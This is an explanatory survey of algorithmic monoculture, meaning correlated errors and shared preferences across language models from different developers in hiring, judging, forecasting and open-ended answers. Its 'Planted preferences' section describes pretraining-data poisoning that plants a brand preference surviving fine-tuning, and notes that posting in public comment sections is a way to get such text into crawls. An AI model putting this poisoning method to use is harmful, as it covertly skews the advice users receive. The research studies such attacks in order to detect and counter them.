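# Correlated preferences and algorithmic monoculture across language models from different developers

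## What it means for separately built models to share a preference

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on different algorithms that behave alike. Researchers first studied it in hiring and lending software and now apply the term to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Models from competing companies often make the same mistakes, express the same opinions and recommend the same brands.

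Suppose someone asks the assistants of three companies which printer to buy, and all three name the same brand. The buyer will probably count that as three opinions in the brand's favour. But if the assistants favour the brand for the same reason, their answers amount to only one opinion. Whether they do depends on where each assistant's preference came from, and so on how the companies train their models.

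### How a model acquires its leanings

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from web crawls, which are bulk copies of public web pages. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the base model on example requests and answers. Next, in direct preference optimization (DPO), the model trains on pairs of answers, one marked better, and learns to favour the better kind. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training rewards the good ones, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

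Most companies keep the details of training secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, released the data and code for every stage of a model family in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two shorter stages, on more selective text and on long documents, added at most 200 billion. Training the larger model took 56 days, about 47 for the base model and 9 for everything after it.

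Two common practices bring one model's output into another model's training. Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs or token probabilities of another (the teacher). Developers also use judge models, which are language models that score or rank other models' answers, to pick the better answer in a DPO pair and to compare finished models.

### Why a better shared algorithm can make the total worse

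The formal study of monoculture began with a model of hiring in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms but that neither can see. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from the only vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluator, but firms that buy from it get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Social welfare is the sum of the two hires' true values.

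The firm that chooses first does better with the more accurate ranking. If both firms use the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator instead, it often gets that evaluator's first choice, because two independent rankings tend to put different people at the top. Under several standard models of ranking error, the evaluator's first choice is better on average than the second choice of an equally accurate algorithm, even when the algorithm ranks someone else first, so the second firm does better with its own evaluator.

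Now let the algorithm's accuracy rise. At some point its quality exactly makes up for the lost independence, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm no longer cares whether it buys too. Write U(H) for the expected value of the first hire when the first firm uses its own evaluator. Write U(AH) for the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second its own evaluator, and U(HH) for the second hire when both used evaluators. At the point of indifference:

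- total with the shared algorithm = U(H) + U(AH)
- total with two evaluators = U(H) + U(HH)

U(HH) is the larger of the two second terms, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. The shared algorithm therefore gives the lower total. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, buying it is each firm's best move whatever the other does, yet both still end up worse off than if it did not exist. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can slow every driver down. Earlier warnings about monoculture concerned rare shocks, like a blight that wipes out a single crop, but this loss occurs under ordinary conditions.

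The loss from sharing a ranking is also small in the 2021 paper's computed examples. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, one case gave a total about 4% lower. Under another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; the 2021 author is Jon Kleinberg) have since proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that self-interested firms reach at least half of the best possible total, with any number of firms and rankings. The proof requires that no candidate has negative value and that each ranking is more likely to order two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If rivals have already hired people worth half of the best total, the outcome includes that value. If they have not, firms could still get at least half by changing rankings, so firms with no reason to change must already be getting that much.

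Raghavan has become partly sceptical of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. When the number of jobs is fixed, using a shared algorithm instead of a mixture changes who is left unemployed but doesn't increase their number. A single algorithm that averaged many independent assessments would outperform the mixture, as it did in their simulations with 1,000 candidates. They also observe that different algorithms make correlated errors anyway, since developers train them on overlapping data. This weakens the case against relying on a single vendor, but it also makes consulting several vendors a less effective way to avoid monoculture.

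Advice differs from hiring in that two people can buy the same printer, so nobody is left with the second choice. But an independent second ranking is still valuable, and the objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling still applies. If everyone follows the option that currently looks best, a good product with an unlucky start may never get another trial. In their simulations, this happened less often when there were separate pools of information.

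### Shared components and shared failures

Competing AI companies do not usually run one another's models, so they do not fit the strict case in which everyone uses the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to systems that share components. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same training data or the same underlying model will fail the same people more often. The paper calls this result outcome homogenization, and defines it as the extent to which a person or group receives a negative outcome from every decision-maker. The abstract of the conference version defines it as the same outcome of any kind, which suits preferences better because a brand recommendation need not be a failure.

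The measure divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected from independent systems with the same accuracy. Suppose three advisers each err in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three err in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If the advisers are identical, all three err in 10% of cases, and the ratio is 100. For two advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the joint error rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%, against 1% under independence. (The 0.09 is 0.1 × 0.9, the variance of an error that occurs one time in ten.) When one of these two advisers is wrong, the other is also wrong 37% of the time, against 10% under independence.

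*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses the same correlation to calculate how many independent votes a group of voters is equivalent to. The formula is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of voters and r is the correlation between their errors. Three advisers with r = 0.3 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent advisers, and with r = 1 they are equivalent to one, as in the printer buyer's case. Nine judge models with an average correlation of 0.391 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6.

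The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained small sets of classifiers on credit and census records, giving the classifiers in each set either the same records or separate samples from the same source. Accuracy hardly differed, but classifiers trained on the same records generally failed together more often. Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers trained from scratch failed together more often than those built on a common model, the reverse of the prediction. The researchers suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch had all picked up the quirks of one small dataset, in which case data would again be the component that mattered.

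Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a follow-up study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, covering 1.7 million data points. In every group, the systems succeeded or failed together more often than the baseline predicted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice.

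### Three explanations of agreement

If two geysers a mile apart nearly always erupted together, most people would suspect a common source underground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* uses this example to illustrate a principle named after the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. According to the principle, if two events coincide more often than chance allows and neither causes the other, they share an earlier cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* adds that the events are independent given that cause: P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C). Philosophers dispute how widely the principle holds, but it helps sort the reasons why models agree.

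Models from different developers can share a preference because they trained on the same pages. There is ample opportunity for this, since Common Crawl supplies all or nearly all of the documents in several open pretraining collections. The resulting agreement can be partial. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models left the same brands out of their shopping advice but promoted different ones. The paper attributes the shared omissions to the web that both companies draw on, and the differing picks partly to post-training.

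A model can copy another's preference by training on its output, whether through distillation or less deliberately. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Either copying or a common ancestor would explain this, and it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

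**Independent arrival.** The models agree because the question leads any competent respondent to that answer. For example, one brand may in fact make the most reliable printer. Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two advisers never err on 73% of questions, and each independently errs 37% of the time on the remaining 27%, which are hard. Each adviser then has an overall error rate of 10%, and both err on about 3.7% of questions. These figures match the earlier example with correlation 0.3, although the two advisers have no connection to each other.

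Whether agreement between models is excessive depends on the null model, which is the assumption about how often independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed leaderboard data with a null model that allows for question difficulty, and much of the apparent excess disappeared. They do not conclude that the models are independent. If all the models in a dataset share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard.

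Models might also agree because they deliberately coordinate, though this is unlikely when they give ordinary advice. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked models to name, say, a city, with or without a reward for matching another player. With the reward, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. But even without the reward, the models matched more often than people did, and a question about which printer to buy offers no reward for matching.

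If two models share a preference because they trained on the same web pages, their agreement should weaken when one developer removes those pages and retrains. If one model copied the preference by training on the other's output, the agreement should weaken when that model is trained without it. If each model arrived at the preference independently, the agreement would survive both changes. Outsiders cannot run these experiments on commercial models, and the causes also overlap, because people post chatbot answers on websites that the next crawl collects.

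### Planted preferences

A planted preference is a leaning towards a brand, claim or opinion that someone deliberately put into a model through its training data. Unlike a backdoor, which stays dormant until a user's message contains a particular string, it is active in ordinary use. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) added invented dialogues to the pretraining data of their own models, such as ones in which an assistant always favours HP printers over Epson. They then tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to the favoured answer, and the leaning was still measurable after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Someone without access to a developer's data would have to get such text onto pages that crawlers collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through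 Computational Propaganda*, estimate that posting in public comment sections is a workable way to do this.

When models from different developers prefer the same printer brand, the cause determines how many models are affected and what would fix it. Text planted in a common source could affect every developer who uses that source, and switching between their assistants would not help a user. Cleaning the source before the next training run would help all those developers. If the preference spreads by copying, it needs to enter only one model that others learn from, and a developer with a clean web crawl could still receive it from a teacher model. If the models arrived at the preference independently, there is nothing to remove, and their agreement is a fair reason to buy that brand.

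Agreement alone is weak evidence that anyone planted a preference. Suppose all three assistants would always name the brand if it had been planted, but would all name it 60% of the time anyway because it leads the market. Seeing them agree multiplies the odds of planting by 1/0.6, so a suspicion of 1% rises to 1.7%. If the brand is obscure and all three would name it only once in a thousand times without planting, the same agreement raises a 1% suspicion to 91%. The result depends mostly on how often the models would agree without planting, and that estimate has to include every innocent cause of agreement. For example, many honest, favorable reviews of a brand from ten years ago may have influenced every model trained on them.

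## Correlated models as recruiters, judges and forecasters

Shared errors matter most when people treat several models' answers as independent opinions. An applicant to ten firms expects ten separate assessments, and a developer that uses another company's model to grade its own expects an outside judgment. Someone who averages several models' forecasts expects their errors to cancel out.

### Hiring

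Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which language models rank the applicants. Twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, the firms had the same vacancy and each interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If 20 firms chose at random, an applicant would have a 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, chance of getting no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The share was somewhat higher when the firms used only models from one company, or only the latest model from each company. If all the firms use the same model, they interview the same quarter of applicants, so 75% get no interview.

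The 0.3% benchmark applies to firms that choose by lottery. Firms with perfect judgement would agree on the top quarter, and they too would leave 75% of applicants without an interview. The 20% therefore includes both shared errors and justified agreement about weak résumés.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate the two. They showed a vacancy and two applicants to ten open models, each from a different developer, and asked which applicant to call back. They then changed only the name and graduation date on one profile, to signal race, gender and age. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called them back less than half the time. If each model independently had an even chance of doing so, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the same models after post-training (all the training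 that follows pretraining) excluded 17.3%.

Most of this increase probably reflects better judgement, since the applicants' fit to the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in post-trained models' callbacks, up from 9.3%. But a shared bias also grew. Eight of the ten models shifted against older applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35. Results from intermediate versions of the Olmo models suggest that this bias came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

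Evidence from real job applications comes from an older kind of software than language models. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor whose classifiers score applicants on how they play online games. The records covered 1,746 positions but only 555 classifiers, so most positions shared a classifier with at least one other. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. If the ten decisions were independent, each with the vendor's average rejection rate of 41.8%, this would happen to about one person in 6,000.

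The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52, so none of them was unemployable. But an applicant would need to submit about 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers also reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and found that the rejections looked independent. This contrast is weaker than it seems, because the experiment's designers had made the résumés about equally appealing, which gave the firms little reason to prefer the same ones.

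Applicants can also get interviews and still end up without a job. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, argue that applicants gain on average when firms share an algorithm. In their model, each firm makes an offer to everyone whose score clears a bar, the bar is set at the level that fills the openings, and applicants take the offer they like best. Suppose 25 firms together have openings for half of the applicants. With one shared score, the same half clears the bar at every firm, and each of them takes their first choice. With separate scores, everyone has 25 chances to clear a bar, so the bar must be higher. If the scores were pure noise, each firm would make offers to only 2.7% of applicants, and most people with an offer would have just one. The same number of people find work either way, but with a shared score they get jobs they like better.

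However, a strong candidate whose shared score happens to be low gets no offers, although at least one firm would almost certainly have made one if firms used separate scores. Firms also lose by missing these candidates. When there are many firms and errors are rarely extreme, firms using separate scores select almost exactly the best applicants, even if each score is inaccurate. Peng and Garg also leave out biases against particular groups, such as the age bias above.

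The simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, supported much of this. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got firms they preferred, but the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model, so a shared model reduces the advantage of people who can apply widely. Firms hired best when they used each developer's latest model. Those models' errors were more correlated than the errors of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

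Scholars also disagree about how much the missed interviews matter in themselves. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, argues that consideration by a human recruiter is itself an opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan reply that such consideration is often worth little to someone who does not get the job.

### Judging

A judge model without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and another model on 60, and both are wrong on 18. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 18, the judge accepts about 11 wrong answers. It also rejects the other model's right answers to the two questions that only the judge got wrong, so it gives the other model a score of about 69% instead of 60%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models' answers to grade other models. The judges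 overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the term "affinity bias" for a judge's tendency to favour models similar to itself. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and free-form versions. From the multiple-choice answers, they calculated each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. Their similarity score, CAPA, is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 when they agree fully. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong.

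The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84, partly because models that resemble a capable judge are often accurate themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had answered 51% correctly on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

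Shared mistakes could explain all of this even if judges don't prefer familiar writing. It is less clear whether judges also favour their own writing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored their own texts about a point higher than other models' texts and Grok 4.3 scored its own lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's ranking of its own medical answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did, and revealing which model wrote it changed the gap by only about 8%. This may not be favouritism either, since a model that gives an answer because it thinks it is correct will probably judge it correct again.

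Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

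A judge can also be related to the model it grades through training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after the inflated score a judge gives to a model trained on output from the judge or a related model. The researchers had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a small base model on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the student models against one another. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two. The leakage score is the average of this excess and the one Gemini gives its own student.

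For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one base model and 27.9% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. That could mean that neither judge had a bias, but two judges with the same bias would also score zero, because the measure records only where they differ. The score fell as the relation between the judge and the source of the training data became more distant:

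| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

The second row matters most for how preferences spread, because the judge's influence lost little strength there despite passing through an intermediate model. The judges could not identify their own students' answers much better than chance, but a small text classifier could tell the three students apart with 82% accuracy. The differences were partly stylistic, and rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

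When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, the judge's bias can change the model as well as its grade. In the idealised mathematics of direct preference optimization (DPO), training multiplies the model's odds of giving answer A rather than B by a factor that depends on how strongly the judge prefers A. Suppose one model gives A 50% of the time and another gives it 30% of the time, so they give the same answer 50% of the time. If training multiplies both models' odds by 9, they give A 90% and 79% of the time, and give the same answer about 74% of the time. If the judge would also have answered A, both models have moved towards the judge.

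Li and colleagues found some evidence that models pick up a judge's leanings when trained on its verdicts. Students trained on their judge's verdicts through DPO had a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained to copy its answers. The experiment did not test whether models from different developers become more alike, or whether the leanings include a preference for particular brands. Models may also learn less from teachers that are similar to them. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike.

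### Forecasting

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors, measured as forecast minus outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had pairwise correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some of the questions dated from 2019, so the models may have seen the results in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence, but excluding them changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

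A more serious problem is that every model's error on a question is the difference between its forecast and the same outcome, so errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the questions resolve yes. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not establish Spiro's conclusion that the three models function as a single oracle. A better sign of shared error is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

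*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by comparing the forecasts themselves, on 113 questions that opened after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while those from Grok 4 and a model the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting differed more.

Such differences make an average of several forecasts more accurate. Its squared error equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If two models give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their squared errors average 0.10, the variance is 0.01, and the combined forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Dropping Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where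 constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones 100, although Grok ranked only third on its own. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Because there were so few questions, the order of these effects is more reliable than their sizes.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would later predict. They were also moving towards the true outcome, and once Spiro controlled for that, no clear influence remained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so the result is inconclusive. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

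The influence may have run from people to models. Before ChatGPT, the community's errors across five subject areas already correlated with the models' errors at 0.87. This fits the idea that the models learned common human errors from their training text, but five data points are too few to confirm it.

### Training models whose errors differ

A developer could try to train models that are accurate but fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether one dataset can yield several accurate predictors that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on whether the errors come from the data or from randomness in the learning algorithm.

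If the errors come from the algorithm's random choices, running it again on the same data helps. Let q be the chance that one run gets a given person wrong, and ρ the chance that two samples of data lead to different predictions about that person when the random choices stay the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that when q is below one half, the chance that k runs all get the person wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)^k for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible samples. With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the chance that three runs all get the person wrong is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of samples.

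Rerunning helps little if the errors come from the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified applicants whom a predictor can recognise only from examples. A sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every predictor trained on it may then reject the whole group. Reducing that chance to below 1% takes about 4,600 records. Training each predictor on a separate sample is a more direct remedy, because predictors trained on independent data make independent errors. Cohen and colleagues consider separate samples more practical than rerunning, because algorithms with a small ρ need much more data.

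The proofs cover yes-or-no classification, and Cohen and colleagues leave generative models to future work. Still, results from language models suggest the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in their training seed, above the average of 0.24 between different models. By contrast, Aitchison and colleagues fine-tuned a forecaster on extra forecasting questions, and it was among the most useful additions to the team. Developers who share a web crawl would likewise need different data, because new random choices in training would not remove an error that comes from the crawl.

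## The same answers to open-ended questions

In hiring, judging and forecasting, some answers are better than others, so accurate models will agree to some extent. When models are asked for a metaphor or the name of a tree, many answers are equally good, so accuracy cannot explain why they pick the same one. But people have favourites too, so the null model still has to allow for answers that would occur to almost anyone.

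### Artificial Hivemind and its reanalysis

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4, a dataset they call Infinity-Chat. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each request from every model, using settings that make word choice fairly random.

The comparison used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's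 GPT-4o averaged 0.81. Both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to describe a range of iPhone cases.

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five models gave 1,250 answers, which formed two visible groups on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings. Answers in the larger group compared time to a river, and those in the smaller group compared it to a weaver.

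Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute both the example and the measure. They collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, including 750 metaphors about time. A two-dimensional map of these metaphors captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings. Grouping the full embeddings by three different methods produced between 4 and 52 clusters, depending on the topic and method, rather than two.

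The number of clusters depends heavily on the method, so the content of the answers is better evidence. A language model recorded what each answer compared time to, which was sometimes several things. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. Weaving appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%, so the original description of it as the second cluster was wrong. Agreement on the river is still very strong, since two new answers drawn at random would both mention one about 65% of the time. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so this topic overstates how alike models' metaphors usually are.

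The other dispute is about the null model. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and a rough length, so their embeddings are similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times that share, so an effect remains under the stricter null model.

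However, the 61% describes pairs of answers from the same model, so it is evidence that models repeat themselves rather than that they agree with each other. The lowest average similarity between different models is 0.71, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. The shared river is better evidence of agreement between different developers' models than any of the similarity scores.

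In another version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues make more modest claims. They describe the two groups as regions of the map, and the scores for unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. People might also agree on comparing time to a river, since they have done so since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

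They also tested whether rewording a request produces more varied answers. The most effective wording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the pooled answers on a topic then varied along 120 dimensions of the embedding instead of 44. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the share it could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording can therefore make the most common idea less frequent, but it is less clear that new ideas replace it.

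### The One-Word Census

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking 105 models from more than 20 developers for one-word answers. Each model received each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times with no other instructions. A program then merged plurals and spelling variants and counted exact matches.

Each answer gets a score called surprisal, which is high when other models rarely give that answer:

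surprisal = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave the answer, N is the total number of answers they gave to that request, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 to n keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", 790 of them "oak", and named 10 different trees in all. "Oak" scores −log₂(791/842), or 0.09 bits. An answer the others gave 20 times scores 5.3 bits. An answer none of them gave raises V to 11 and scores 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each additional bit means its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

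The actual answers were about as uniform as in this example. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for a tree, "hammer" 95% for a tool, and "rose" 92% for a flower. In 28 of the 96 categories, the most common answer across all models made up at least 80% of the answers. When Parikh asked the models simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity" and about 5% were "apple", the next most common word.

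Other categories were less uniform. The most common virtue, honesty, made up only 23% of answers, and the median share for the most common answer across categories was 58%. Someone who asked three randomly chosen models for a tree would get "oak" from all three about 86% of the time. In a category where the most common answer had a 58% share, all three would give that answer only about 20% of the time.

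The 87 models from major developers were slightly more uniform than the whole panel, so the agreement does not come from small or obscure models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the highest, 5.30. Models that hobbyists or small companies had tuned to play characters averaged 2.50, compared with 1.54 for those of the leading US developers. "Oak" also led 95% of the replies when Parikh left out the one-word limit, which suggests that the limit did not create the agreement. Reasoning before answering led to more common answers in 22 of 25 models that allow users to turn it off.

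Models that avoided the most common answer usually agreed on the alternative. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard, and of the inventors other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. In an earlier panel of 44 models, asking for an unusual fruit raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan together still made up 78% of the answers.

This shared second choice complicates any search for related models. If two models both say "mustard", they may have nothing in common except that both avoided "ketchup". A simple test for shared rare answers flagged 259 of the 5,460 pairs of models. Once Parikh adjusted for how often each model avoids the most common answer, and how rare its alternatives tend to be, no pair stood out. With only 96 categories, the test could easily miss a real link between two models. Pooling the data by family gave a clearer result. For 56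 of 93 models, the model with the most similar rare answers belonged to the same family, compared with about 43 expected after the same adjustment.

### Whether people agree as much

The census also has an imperfect human baseline. In a study from around 2004, US undergraduates listed as many examples as they could of various categories, and Parikh used each person's first example. The models agreed with each other more than the people did in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer had a share of 69% among models and 36% among people. Only 31% of the students named oak first. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, which the models hardly ever did.

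Each model answered eight times, which could exaggerate the agreement. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison with one vote per model, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The models' answers were as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 answers, and the people's as if split evenly among 8.9.

Models could have learned people's habits and then exaggerated them. Suppose people give one answer 40% of the time and three others 20% each. If a model raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales them to add up to 1, it gives the most common answer 84% of the time. Sampling at a quarter of the normal temperature (the setting that controls randomness) has this effect, and training can have a similar one. Separately built models would then agree with each other far more than people do, even if no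 model had copied another.

This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because models and people had the same most common answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. The models also rarely gave some answers that people often give. Orange was the first fruit that 14% of the students named, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Part of the difference may arise because students in 2004 poorly represent everyone who writes on the web.

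The models do not simply choose the most common word either. In only 14 of the 96 categories, the modal answer was also the one that appears most often in general text, among all the answers the models gave. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot", but models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" only 4 times in 828. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in general-text frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had chosen among their own answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answer would have had an average share of 12% instead of the actual 63%.

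This test rules out overall word frequency as the explanation, but the web could still be the source. A word can be rare overall and still be a common example of its category. "Carrot", for instance, might be rarer than "potato" in all text but still be the usual example in lists of vegetables. "Serendipity" appears on many lists of favourite English words, which may matter more than its rarity elsewhere when a model is asked to pick a word. Testing this would require counts of how often each word appears as an example in pretraining data, which Parikh did not have.

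### Comparison with a web search, and change over time

A one-word answer shows only a model's first choice, but a longer answer contains many claims, which a model could vary more. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

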